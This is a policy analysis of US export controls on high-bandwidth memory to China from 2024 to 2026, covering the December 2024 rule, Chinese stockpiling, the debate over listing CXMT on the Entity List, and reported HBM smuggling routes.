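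The drafters could also have limited the memory bandwidth of finished packages, so that a weak processor with a lot of HBM would need a licence. That would have closed the gap but restricted chips that BIS had chosen to leave on sale.

### Dates, China's response and later amendments

BIS released the rule on December 2, 2024, and it took effect that day, but companies did not have to comply with the HBM provisions until December 31. This gave Chinese buyers another four weeks to add to their stockpiles. BIS also let shipments continue without a licence if they were already on their way on January 6, 2025, to fill an actual order and were completed by February 3.

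China retaliated by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and restricting graphite exports, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). The chip and defence industries use several of these materials. The measures put pressure on American manufacturers but did not replace the HBM that Chinese companies could no longer buy.

The HBM entry has changed little since. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) revised other parts of the December rule and extended the public comment period to March 14, but did not change the density threshold. The bureau also made more use of HBM as a warning sign in its controls on logic chips. It had already been telling chipmakers since October 2023 that a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors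 very probably needed a licence.

Under the January rule, chip foundries and packaging companies must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI processor unless they can show otherwise. One way to do so is for an approved packaging company to attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. This limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 for packages without HBM, but stays at 30 billion for those with it. In February, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published a correction under the same title, reprinting the whole entry with the same HBM threshold and destinations.

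The most important later change came in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began to consider applications case by case for exports to China of finished accelerators such as Nvidia's H200, if their TPP was below 21,000 and their total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. BIS thus introduced a memory bandwidth limit for finished packages as a condition for easing a restriction. The change did not apply to HBM sold separately, which has its own licensing policy. A Chinese company might now get a licence to buy HBM3E inside an H200, but BIS would still presume denial of an application for the stacks alone.

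Two smaller amendments followed. *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) removed Cambodia from Country Group D:5, effective February 3, after the State Department ended its arms embargo on the country. HBM shipments to Cambodia no longer need a licence under this entry, unless they are for a company from China or another D:5 country. In April, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave chip designers until the end of the year to apply for approved status under the January 2025 rule. That amendment changed dates in the note on logic chips and did not ease the HBM controls.

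## Chinese stockpiling of Samsung HBM in 2024

Chinese companies began buying extra HBM early in 2024, mostly from Samsung, which gave them much longer to prepare for the HBM rule than the four weeks between its release and the compliance date. They kept buying as press reports about the coming restriction grew more specific. SemiAnalysis estimates that they bought 13 million stacks. Huawei relied on this memory for its accelerators in 2025.

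### How buyers learned what was coming

According to Grunewald and Akula, there were signs of the rule for nine months before it. In the spring, US officials pressed South Korea to restrict China's access to chip technology, according to Fortune (2024). By June they were considering limits on HBM itself, van Gerven (2024) noted in *US mulls gate-all-around, HBM export curbs*. They also lobbied Japan and the Netherlands for tighter controls, but The Asia Business Daily, in *China AI Chip Development Completely Blocked*, expected both governments to wait until after November's US presidential election.

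The report that told Chinese buyers most about which memory they would lose came on July 31. According to *U.S. weighs new restrictions on China’s access to AI memory chips* (2024), unnamed officials and others told Bloomberg that the new rule would cover HBM2 and everything newer, would stop sales by all three producers and could come out in late August. The final rule came out three months later than that, but the products it covered were close to those described.

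A week later, Reuters reported that Chinese firms were already stockpiling Samsung HBM. Dawn's *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (2024), which carries the Reuters text, cites three unnamed sources. They said Huawei, Baidu and several start-ups had increased their purchases since early in the year. Tencent and some satellite manufacturers were also buying, and Haawking, a chip-design start-up, had recently ordered from Samsung. Most of the demand was for HBM2E, then two generations behind the best available. One source said Huawei was using Samsung's HBM2E in its Ascend accelerators.

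Huawei's place on the Entity List made it difficult for Samsung to supply the company directly. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) write in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Samsung sold HBM to other Chinese customers, which passed it on to Huawei. If so, Samsung's customer list is a poor guide to who ended up with the memory.

The warnings continued through the autumn. In September Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, publicly urged South Korea's chipmakers to supply HBM to the United States and its allies, according to *US ups pressure on South Korea to join China chip curbs* (Jo, 2024). On November 27, five days before BIS released the rule, *U.S. preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals* (Hawkins, 2024) reported that the rule could appear the following week and would include HBM.

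### Why Samsung had HBM to sell

Samsung had spare HBM because it was losing the competition for Nvidia's orders. SK Hynix, Nvidia's main supplier, had sold all its HBM for 2024 and nearly all for 2025, and was shifting production to HBM3E. Micron had stopped selling HBM to China after Beijing restricted its chips in 2023. Samsung supplied HBM3 for the H20, a weaker Nvidia accelerator designed for China, but was struggling to meet Nvidia's requirements for newer memory. In January 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Samsung still had to "engineer a new design", according to The Edge Malaysia's *Samsung warns of slow AI chip sales in 1Q* (2025).

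Samsung did not publish China's share of its HBM business, and estimates vary. One of the Reuters sources put it at about 30% of HBM revenue in the first half of 2024, while analysts cited by The Edge Malaysia said about 20%. South Korea's trade ministry called it a small portion when the rule came out, according to DIGITIMES, though the ministry had reason to reassure investors.

Samsung's total sales in China are a poor guide to its HBM sales there. They rose 81.6% in the first half of 2024, to 32.3 trillion won ($24.1 billion), but Jo reports that SK Hynix's total sales in China rose even faster, by 121.7%. SK Hynix was selling most of its HBM elsewhere, so other products must account for much of its increase.

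### The count of 13 million stacks

The most detailed estimate of the stockpile comes from SemiAnalysis. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that Samsung had directly supplied China with 11.4 million stacks, including 7 million in the month between the rule's announcement and its compliance date. Other suppliers and shipping routes brought the total to 13 million.

These figures come from SemiAnalysis's own data, and the article doesn't explain how the stacks were counted. It is also imprecise about timing. It assigns the 7 million to one month, then says Samsung exported as much as it could "in that one quarter". If the shipments were spread over October to December, they would have had much less to do with the compliance date.

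Other accounts use the same total but divide it differently:

| Account | Total (million stacks) | How the total breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* | 13 | All stockpiled by Huawei before the ban, with Samsung the largest supplier |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 13 | 7 from Samsung in the gap, 4.4 from Samsung at other times, 1.6 from other sources |
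| Grunewald and Akula, February 2026 | 13 | 6 from Samsung before the announcement, 7 from Samsung in the gap |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 13 | 80% to Huawei, 20% to other Chinese companies |

Grunewald and Akula probably got their 6 million by subtracting 7 million from 13 million. That would credit Samsung with the 1.6 million stacks that SemiAnalysis attributes to other sources. The agreement among all four accounts on the total is only weak confirmation of it, because they probably all come from one count.

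Samsung's HBM revenue in the fourth quarter of 2024 was 1.9 times that of the third, according to The Korea Times (2025), which is consistent with a rush of Chinese orders. But Samsung had also begun selling HBM3E by then, and it blamed geopolitical issues for a result slightly below expectations. That explanation is hard to reconcile with its having just shipped 7 million stacks to beat a deadline. Samsung then warned of weak HBM sales in early 2025, partly because of the US restrictions and partly because large customers were waiting for its improved HBM3E.

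The 7 million stacks would have been worth more than $1 billion, or at least $143 each, by Grunewald and Akula's estimate. Samsung could not have made them in response to the announcement. Epoch AI assumes five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing an accelerator, and making the memory takes much of that time. Stacks that left South Korea in December must have come from inventory or from wafers Samsung had started months before. If the 7 million figure is right, the long period of signalling made the December surge possible.

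### What the stockpile could build

The Ascend 910C uses eight HBM stacks, so 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million chips if no packages failed. At 16 GB per stack, the total capacity is 208 million GB.

Huawei didn't get all of this memory, and it wasted some in packaging. Epoch AI estimates how much remained at the start of 2026. It assumes that 80% of the stacks went to Huawei and that 80% of packages worked. It then subtracts the memory used in about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, an earlier accelerator with 64 GB, and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB. Epoch AI does the calculation in gigabytes, but it is easier to follow in 16 GB stacks:

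| Step | Million stacks |
|---|---|
| Huawei's share: 80% of 13 million | 10.4 |
| In working 910Bs: 300,000 × 4 | 1.2 |
| In working 910Cs: 610,000 × 8 | 4.9 |
| Total used, including failed packages: 6.1 ÷ 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Left entering 2026: 10.4 − 7.6 | 2.8 |

The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough to start 350,000 packages, of which 280,000 would work. Epoch AI raises this to 430,000 because it thinks Huawei also used smuggled HBM in 2025 and so saved some of the stockpile. It expects Huawei to use up the rest in 2026.

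The remainder is the difference between two large and uncertain numbers, so small changes in the assumptions affect it a lot. If Huawei received 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, it would have had enough for only 150,000 more 910Cs, compared with 410,000 more if it received 90%.

SemiAnalysis expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. Much of its disagreement with Epoch AI seems to come from which chips each group counts. SemiAnalysis put Ascend shipments at 507,000 in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If all the other chips were 910Bs, the total would contain about 7.9 million stacks, or 9.8 million after allowing for Epoch AI's packaging losses. That would use up almost all of Huawei's 10.4 million stacks. Epoch AI subtracts only production from late 2024 onwards, which makes sense if Huawei built its earlier chips with memory from outside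 the 13 million stacks.

### Why Huawei can't use the old stacks in its newest chip

The leftover HBM2E stacks hold too little memory for the Ascend 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 with faster memory, which Huawei scheduled for the fourth quarter of 2026. The 950DT has room for only four stacks, and even its smaller version has 96 GB of memory, so each stack must hold 24 GB. The stockpiled stacks hold 16 GB each.

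Bandwidth is a bigger problem. The 950DT's 4 TB/s requires about 1,000 GB/s from each stack, and HBM2E provides at most 461 GB/s. Four HBM2E stacks would deliver about 1.8 TB/s, barely more than the 1.6 TB/s of the cheaper Ascend 950PR, which probably doesn't use HBM. The 910C gets around 3.2 TB/s from eight stacks at about 400 GB/s each, which is within HBM2E's limit.

Huawei could in principle design a new package with room for more memory stacks, but its older 910C already fits the stockpiled ones. Epoch AI therefore assigns the rest of the stockpile to additional 910Cs and assumes that the 950DT will use newer HBM, either smuggled or made in China.

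### Time for allies and time for buyers

US officials had reasons to move slowly. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said in December 2024 that she had to make sure China couldn't buy restricted goods from Japan, South Korea or Europe instead, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Japan Times (2024) reported that South Korea's trade minister wanted "carrots" in return for compliance. American toolmakers were also lobbying against restrictions that would leave their Japanese and Dutch rivals free to sell.

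These concerns apply more to chipmaking tools than to HBM. If American companies stop selling a tool, a Japanese or Dutch company may fill the order. China had no comparable alternative for HBM, because US rules could reach all three main producers. But BIS put HBM in the same package as the tools, so the HBM restriction was delayed while officials negotiated over the rest.

CSIS argued that the delay would "significantly hurt" the controls. The United States had been updating its chip restrictions about once a year, while Chinese companies could place large orders within weeks. Stockpiling reduced the harm to sellers and their Chinese customers, but the stockpiled tools and HBM also made it easier for China to make its own chips. Grunewald and Akula want future controls imposed with as little notice as possible, even if allies have not fully agreed.

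A restriction imposed without warning might also have been harder to enforce. BIS depends on South Korea's cooperation to find out where the stacks go, and the South Korean government might have been less willing to help if it had learned of the restriction on the day it took effect. Patel and colleagues blame the stockpile on months of advance publicity, but they also want closer work with South Korea on enforcement. Close consultation would make it hard to keep a planned restriction completely secret.

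The December grace period for HBM is harder to defend, because by then the consultations were over and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not have to give every provision the same grace period. It made some parts of the rule binding on December 2, including new warning signs that exporters had to check for. It could have done the same for HBM, perhaps with exemptions for shipments to non-Chinese customers. When BIS put Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List in 2018, it gave one day's notice.

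Epoch AI's assumptions allow a rough estimate of how much the gap helped Huawei. If Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in that month and Huawei received 80% of them, those 5.6 million stacks were enough for 560,000 working 910Cs. Without them, Huawei would have had 4.8 million stacks instead of 10.4 million. That is 2.8 million fewer than it used by the end of 2025, so it would have made about 280,000 fewer 910Cs that year and had no stacks left for 2026.

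That is probably an upper estimate of what immediate compliance would have achieved. Chinese buyers had expected a rule since the summer, and they might have taken delivery sooner if they had expected no grace period. Samsung might also have sold them more of its inventory in November. To prevent most of the stockpiling, BIS would have had to act before the July reports, or at least keep the details out of the press.

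## DRAM equipment controls and the dispute over listing CXMT, 2024 to 2026

Once China uses up its 2024 stockpile, its main lawful source of loose HBM stacks will be its own memory makers, which still need foreign tools. The December 2024 package therefore tightened controls on chipmaking equipment as well as on HBM. BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, but left out CXMT, the Chinese company best placed to make HBM in quantity. Whether to add CXMT has been in dispute ever since.

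### Two rules for foreign-made tools

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had found that Chinese companies of concern were still buying tools made outside the United States that depended on American technology, so it created two new foreign direct product rules. The first covers a short list of the most advanced tools and applies to shipments to anyone in China. The second covers a far longer list, including tools that are also useful for older chips, but at first it applied only to companies marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. BIS gave 16 organisations that mark in December 2024.

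Both rules go further than the one BIS used for HBM. They cover a foreign tool if it contains even one chip from a factory that uses certain American equipment, and BIS presumes that every chip factory does. CSIS thought this could in principle cover every chipmaking tool in the world, even one that a Chinese company built with Chinese chips. US officials don't expect Chinese toolmakers to comply, but American and allied companies that break the rules risk heavy penalties. The rules also ended a legal argument about American toolmakers, which had been expanding production abroad so they could keep shipping to China. A tool that an American company builds in Malaysia, for example, now clearly falls under US controls.

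BIS then exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, from most of these controls. ASML can ship an advanced scanner to China from the Netherlands without an American licence, though it may need a Dutch one. It would need an American licence to ship the same machine from Singapore. BIS justified the exemption by noting that these governments belong to multilateral export control groups and have the authority to control the important tools. BIS did not require them to refuse any particular sale.

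Japan put immersion lithography and other advanced tools on its control list in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same in September 2024. But each government decides which licences to grant, and Grunewald and Akula write that Dutch and Japanese companies can still sell older immersion scanners to China. A chipmaker can print finer patterns with these by exposing the same layer several times, though this causes more defects and slows production. In January 2025 BIS added controls on equipment and software for improving the resolution or alignment of such scanners.

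South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not among the 33 exempt countries. American officials told CSIS that the exemption gave South Korea a reason to adopt similar controls. CSIS thought South Korea might prefer not to, because China would be less likely to punish it for a US restriction than for its own.

### How BIS redefined advanced DRAM

Many of the equipment controls depend on what a factory makes. A DRAM maker could get around the 18-nanometre half-pitch test of October 2022 by fitting more memory into the same area without printing finer lines, either with a more compact cell or by stacking dies, as in HBM. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced half-pitch with two measurements of the chip, cell area and bit density. Six weeks later it moved both thresholds to cover more chips and added a third test, the number of through-silicon vias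 (TSVs) in each die (BIS, 2025). These controls apply if a factory's chips meet any one of the three tests.

| Test | December 2024 | January 2025 | CXMT's G4 DDR5 chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell area (µm²) | Below 0.0019 | Below 0.0026 | 0.0020 |
| Bit density (Gb/mm²) | Above 0.288 | Above 0.20 | 0.239 |
| TSVs per die | No test | More than 3,000 | Not an HBM die |

BIS had to change the thresholds so soon because G4, the process behind CXMT's first DDR5 chips, fell just outside both December tests (last column). Until the January thresholds took effect, an American supplier could have argued that a plant making CXMT's newest memory was not advanced.

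BIS had taken the December numbers from an industry roadmap, which models an 18-nanometre cell as 0.00194 square micrometres. This is the theoretical area of a 6F² layout (6 × 18² = 1,944 square nanometres), and real cells are larger. G4 has a nominal feature size of 16 nanometres, but its cell is larger than the roadmap's 18-nanometre cell. SemiWiki gives the spacing of the two sets of wires that cross at each G4 cell as 41.7 and 47.9 nanometres, which makes the cell's area 1,997 square nanometres.

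The January thresholds probably cover CXMT's previous process, the 18-nanometre G3, too. The G4 cell is 20% smaller than the G3 cell, according to TechInsights measurements reported by DIGITIMES. That implies a G3 cell area of about 0.0025 square micrometres, just under the new limit. BIS named no companies and said only that the revision would cover DRAM plants that the December definition had missed.

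The TSV test matters most for HBM. BIS measures density over a whole stack, so even Samsung's first HBM2, with 32 gigabits on about 92 square millimetres, exceeds either threshold at 0.35 gigabits per square millimetre. A single die from that stack holds only 8 gigabits, or about 0.09 per square millimetre, so a factory that made such dies and sent them elsewhere for stacking might have claimed that its product was not advanced. Each die had more than 5,000 TSVs, so the January TSV test would cover the factory whatever process it used.

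In January, BIS also made a change that got less attention, extending the second equipment rule beyond companies with the Footnote 5 mark to any plant in China that makes advanced logic chips or DRAM, if the seller knows or has reason to know what the plant makes. Much of CXMT's production has therefore been under strict controls since early 2025, at least on paper, although the company is not on the Entity List.

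### Why BIS left CXMT out in 2024

Grunewald and Akula attribute CXMT's omission to extensive Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, a toolmaker that got 45% of its revenue from China. Private lobbying is hard to verify, and CXMT accounted for only part of that 45%. But the explanation fits the other concessions BIS made to Japan in the same package.

Japan objected even though Tokyo Electron's shipments from Japan were largely exempt from the new rules. One likely reason is that a DRAM line needs tools from many suppliers. If CXMT couldn't get American machines, it would probably have to delay new lines and order fewer Japanese machines as well. Japan's government might also have expected the United States to ask it to match the listing, which would have been awkward because Japanese law gives the government much less power than BIS has to restrict exports to a named company.

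Grunewald and Akula also write that BIS put CXMT on a narrower list instead, but the Pentagon compiles that list, under Section 1260H of a defence law, and added CXMT in January 2025. Because a different department made the decision, it is weak evidence that BIS offered a lesser penalty as a compromise.

### How long CXMT's stockpile of tools might last

CXMT had plenty of time to stockpile equipment, including immersion scanners from ASML, before any listing. Grunewald and Akula cite an analysis that found it had probably acquired enough to produce HBM through 2026 or 2027. After that, CXMT would have trouble expanding output of its current HBM and developing newer generations.

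Unlike HBM stacks, which are used up in production, a scanner can work for many years if its owner can get parts and maintenance. The estimate is therefore better understood as how long CXMT could keep adding capacity than as when production would stop. The stockpile could last longer than estimated because CXMT has since been able to order more tools, or run out sooner because it is also equipping new factories.

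If the estimate is about right, the best time to list CXMT has partly passed. In December 2024, the company would have had enough tools for two or three years of expansion. It may have a smaller supply now, so a listing could affect its expansion sooner, but it also has more working capacity, which a listing would not remove.

### The dispute from May 2025 to December 2026

According to reports in May 2025, BIS was considering adding CXMT to the Entity List. It did not add the company, and Grunewald and Akula think the administration shelved the proposal for diplomatic reasons.

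On September 30, 2025, BIS published a related measure, the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. That November it suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it until January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) described the extension as giving the truce more time.

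The Affiliates Rule would not directly affect CXMT while the company is unlisted, but it would make a listing much simpler. As long as BIS suspends the rule, listing the parent company would not automatically cover a subsidiary that owns a factory, so BIS would have to name each such subsidiary and watch for new ones.

As of November 12, 2026, BIS had posted no additions to the list since October 2025, its longest pause in over a decade. Shepardson (2026), in *Trump’s Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*, cites a Reuters report from June that the administration had held off on listing CXMT, the AI developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks. CXMT's absence from the list is therefore no longer much evidence of what officials think of CXMT in particular.

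BIS has continued to issue other controls during the truce. Its newest chip rule took effect on November 19 and requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The administration seems more willing to restrict types of products and uses than to list Chinese companies.

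The Pentagon has been firmer, keeping CXMT on the Section 1260H list after a review in June 2026, and CXMT sued in August to get off it, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026). The designation limits the Pentagon's own dealings with CXMT but does not restrict tool sales, so the suit is mostly separate from the Entity List question. BIS could still list CXMT under its own, fairly low standard of evidence if the company wins, and would not have to act if it loses. A win would still help CXMT politically, because the military designation is an obvious argument for adding it to the Entity List.

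On November 12, Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that CXMT "poses a growing risk to our economic prosperity and military superiority". Cotton wanted Lutnick to deny CXMT American technology and bar it from the US market. The same day, Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that Lutnick and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler explain why they had not closed loopholes in the export controls. Shepardson reports that the White House expressed complete confidence in Lutnick.

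Legislation could help without naming CXMT. In April 2025 Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would protect people who report export violations and pay them from the resulting penalties. This might be quite useful for controls that depend on what a factory makes, since its staff and suppliers know far more about its output than BIS does. The bill would do little about sales that are currently legal.

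### The case for listing CXMT

CXMT is the company most likely to give China a large domestic supply of HBM, but it still depends on foreign equipment suppliers. Grunewald and Akula name ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron among them. CXMT needs these companies for spare parts, software and skilled maintenance as well as new machines. If it lost this support, the yield of its existing lines could fall over time.

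A listing would also be much easier to apply than the present controls, which require a supplier to judge whether a particular plant makes DRAM that is past one of the thresholds. This is hardest for a new plant, which the buyer could later convert to advanced memory. BIS tried to reduce the problem in December 2024 with new warning signs. It told suppliers to investigate if, for example, a plant that supposedly makes older chips orders tools for advanced ones, or a building is physically connected to an advanced factory.

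These checks still depend on suppliers asking and buyers answering honestly. Industry sources told CSIS that several Chinese chipmakers, including SMIC and YMTC, had used shell companies and partner firms to deceive American exporters. Exporters had asked BIS to publicly identify the advanced factories. BIS agreed in the December rule that naming them would make the controls more effective, and by that reasoning it should have named CXMT.

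Supporters of listing CXMT can also point to its record. At an industry conference in late 2023, it presented an experimental DRAM with an 18-nanometre half-pitch, which was at the limit of the rule then in force. Tom's Hardware reported this as an apparent violation, and SemiAnalysis wrote that CXMT had openly flaunted its violation of several export controls. That charge goes a little too far, because the rule required suppliers to get licences and did not forbid CXMT to develop a chip with tools it already had. But the presentation showed that CXMT was working on advanced DRAM, which any supplier should have taken into account. The design used a 4F² cell, which at 18 nanometres has an area of about 0.0013 square micrometres, well below even the December 2024 threshold for advanced DRAM.

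### The case against

Opponents argue that listing CXMT would mostly hurt American toolmakers. Tokyo Electron and ASML could keep selling from their home countries, and might take orders from Applied Materials or Lam. CSIS saw South Korea as another likely source of replacements for some deposition tools, which add thin layers of material to a wafer. BIS partly accepts this argument. Under the Footnote 5 rule, it considers licence applications case by case if a foreign tool outside the controls does the same job, unless the company's Entity List entry sets a different policy.

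ASML left Fujian Jinhua's plant within days of the United States listing that company, which is a reason to doubt that allied companies would fill the whole gap. But CXMT is a far bigger customer, and BIS has since given Dutch and Japanese exporters a formal exemption, so allied companies would probably be much slower to leave this time unless their own governments told them to. Grunewald and Akula want the United States to persuade Japan to change its law or to find Tokyo Electron other customers, and to revoke Japan's exemption as a last resort. Threatening to revoke the exemption might work, but the United States could also lose Japan's help with the tools that Japan already restricts.

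China could also retaliate, as it did with its mineral export bans in December 2024. In June 2026 it put ten American organisations on its own export control list and banned the sale of goods with both civilian and military uses to them, according to Hsiao (2026), in *China places 10 US entities on export control list, restricts dual-use exports*. Listing CXMT would be much more provocative than most listings, because it would threaten a national champion during a truce in which the United States has already suspended a broader Entity List measure. The administration would have to weigh slower Chinese memory production against the loss of materials that American factories need.

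Memory is also in short supply. Grunewald and Akula estimate that DRAM prices rose 50% in the last quarter of 2025, largely because producers were shifting capacity to HBM. CXMT's new factories would add output when customers badly need it. A listing would not remove its current output from the market, but it could slow the growth in supply and keep prices higher for makers of phones and computers.

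This argument is weaker for the part of CXMT's expansion that goes to HBM, because HBM takes wafers away from ordinary DRAM. It also conflicts directly with Cotton's goal of stopping CXMT from gaining a stronger position in the world market. Achieving that goal would mean less competition for the three companies that profit from the shortage.

### What a listing would and would not stop

The effect of listing CXMT would depend on where a tool comes from and which plant it is for. The table shows the effect if BIS named all of CXMT's subsidiaries and applied the usual licence requirement to every item subject to US export rules.

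| Supply or sale | CXMT unlisted | CXMT listed |
|---|---|---|
| American tools and parts for plants known to make advanced DRAM | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| American tools and parts for CXMT's other plants | Licence needed only for certain tools | Licence needed for all |
| Japanese or Dutch tools shipped from home | Mostly up to Japan or the Netherlands | The same, unless BIS ends the exemptions |
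| Tools shipped from Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia | Licence needed for the most advanced tools, and for many others if the plant makes advanced DRAM | Licence needed for many tools at every plant, if BIS adds the Footnote 5 mark |
| CXMT's own sales of memory | No export licence from BIS needed for ordinary sales | The same |

Listing CXMT would make the largest legal difference at plants whose status is unclear, especially new ones. In practice, it might change more than the table suggests, because suppliers tend to withdraw completely from a listed company, whereas they may interpret a rule about thresholds in their own favour. A listing could therefore make an existing licence requirement fully effective.

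If the United States listed CXMT, the company would keep its installed machines and its stockpile, and it could buy from Chinese toolmakers. It would probably go on making DRAM and some HBM for years. Without allied support, the listing would most likely make CXMT's expansion slower and more expensive. Allied cooperation probably matters more than the listing itself, because if Japan and the Netherlands also stopped sales and servicing, CXMT would find it much harder to equip its new factories, and its existing lines would gradually deteriorate.

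BIS could soften a listing to protect the supply of ordinary memory. In December 2024 it created an exception that lets suppliers send older equipment to certain listed factories if they give 45 days' notice and confirm each year that the factory isn't using the equipment for advanced chips. But a factory qualifies only if it doesn't currently make advanced chips, and CXMT's two most recent processes both appear to count as advanced. BIS would probably have to write a looser exception for CXMT, which would bring back the problem of checking what each plant makes.

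A listing would also fall short of what Cotton asked for, because it would restrict what companies can send to CXMT but would not stop Americans from buying its chips. To bar CXMT from the US market, the government would need a separate restriction on imports or sales.

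## HBM reaching China in breach of the controls, 2025 and 2026

HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix has kept reaching China since the December 2024 rule took effect, though nobody has a reliable figure for the amount. The best-documented route uses the rule's exclusion for HBM packaged with a processor. Traders have the memory attached to a weak processor and recover it once the package is in China. SemiAnalysis described the first known case in April 2025. By November 2026, a broker put the price of an HBM3E stack at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier.

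### CoAsia and Faraday

Patel and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, was supplying HBM2E to Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese company that designs chips for other firms. Faraday had SPIL, a packaging company, join the memory to a cheap logic die, then shipped the packages to China. Patel and colleagues thought the packages were designed to be easy to take apart. They also pointed to CoAsia's revenue, which had surged since the start of 2025, just after the HBM rule took effect.

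Faraday denied breaching export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei, according to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*. Faraday's president, Steve Wang, told the Taipei Times that recovering an HBM unit by desoldering was impossible. His claim is probably too strong. It may be nearly true of an ordinary accelerator, but these packages were allegedly not ordinary, and people in the trade have since described workshops in Shenzhen that recover stacks with heavy losses.

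Faraday's claim that it broke no rules is harder to dismiss. Patel and colleagues themselves called the shipments "technically allowed", because the packages were below the performance thresholds for processors. But TechRadar doubts that such packages meet the exclusion's "dominant function" condition, since almost all their value is in the memory.

Even if the exclusion applies, it covers only the intact package. Once someone removes the stacks, passing them to another Chinese company requires a licence for loose HBM. Supplying Huawei requires a licence in any case, because it is on the Entity List. Whether the export itself breaches the controls may be arguable, but the later steps very probably do.

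SemiAnalysis disclosed the arrangement privately in January 2025, before publishing it. By September, Patel and colleagues believed the flow had stopped, because revenues at CoAsia and Faraday had returned to normal. This is fairly good evidence that those two companies had stopped, but others could have taken over the trade, and Patel and colleagues acknowledged that there might be other sources.

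### The trade in late 2026

In November 2026, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* reported that disguising HBM by packaging it with weak processors "has begun to catch on". *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says* (Stan, 2026), The Next Web's summary of the account, describes one smuggler who runs a chip-design company. Its processors are too weak for any data centre to want, but they give the company a reason to order HBM. Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia combine the processors with the memory. The packages go to Hong Kong as ordinary processors, and couriers take them into mainland China, where workshops keep the memory and throw the processors away.

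Smugglers probably route goods through Hong Kong for practical reasons, since doing so doesn't avoid any US licence requirement. Hong Kong handles a huge trade in electronics, and couriers who carry small loads across the border may leave no customs record on the mainland side.

Most of the memory goes to Huawei's customers, according to *"삼성·SK HBM, 중국서 4000달러에 거래"…미국 수출통제 뚫은 밀수 시장* (한, 2026). Huawei has asked some of them to find HBM for their accelerators themselves, which leaves them with the cost and much of the legal risk. It has told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will use Samsung and SK Hynix memory. Stan writes that the chip will run "largely" on this memory, while 한 mentions only a considerable share. Either way, Huawei apparently doesn't expect Chinese HBM to be enough.

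Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* reports that a teardown of the Ascend 910C found parts from both companies. Huawei could have got the stacks through other buyers, so the finding is consistent with SK Hynix's statement. Huawei also had a large stockpile, so the teardown doesn't prove smuggling after 2024. Korean HBM3E in a new Ascend would be much stronger evidence, since the stockpile was mostly HBM2E.

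The Information spoke to smugglers, Huawei customers and people who know Huawei's supply chain, but said the full extent of the trade was unclear. TechRadar criticised the report for relying on anonymous dealers and giving no shipment volumes, seizures, company names or failure rates. The practice is quite credible even though its scale is uncertain, because SemiAnalysis had described much the same method a year and a half earlier and the gap in the rule is real.

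### What $4,000 buys

The price comes from one broker in Shenzhen, who gave it for a single HBM3E "unit". TechRadar takes this to mean a stack. 한 evidently does too, multiplying the price by the six to eight units in a typical AI chip to get $24,000 to $32,000 for the memory alone.

Manufacturers negotiate HBM contracts privately, so the normal price is uncertain. Epoch AI assumes $15 per GB when it estimates smuggling, and elsewhere calls that figure very conservative. It gives a rough comparison for the two common sizes of HBM3E stack:

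| Stack | Value at $15 per GB | Broker's price per GB | Broker's price ÷ value at $15 per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 GB | $360 | $167 | 11 |
| 36 GB | $540 | $111 | 7 |

The true markup may be smaller, because a worldwide memory shortage has also raised legal prices. If the contract price were $30 per GB, the broker's price would be about four to six times as high, similar to the markup on complete Nvidia servers. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, found B300 servers on offer for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price.

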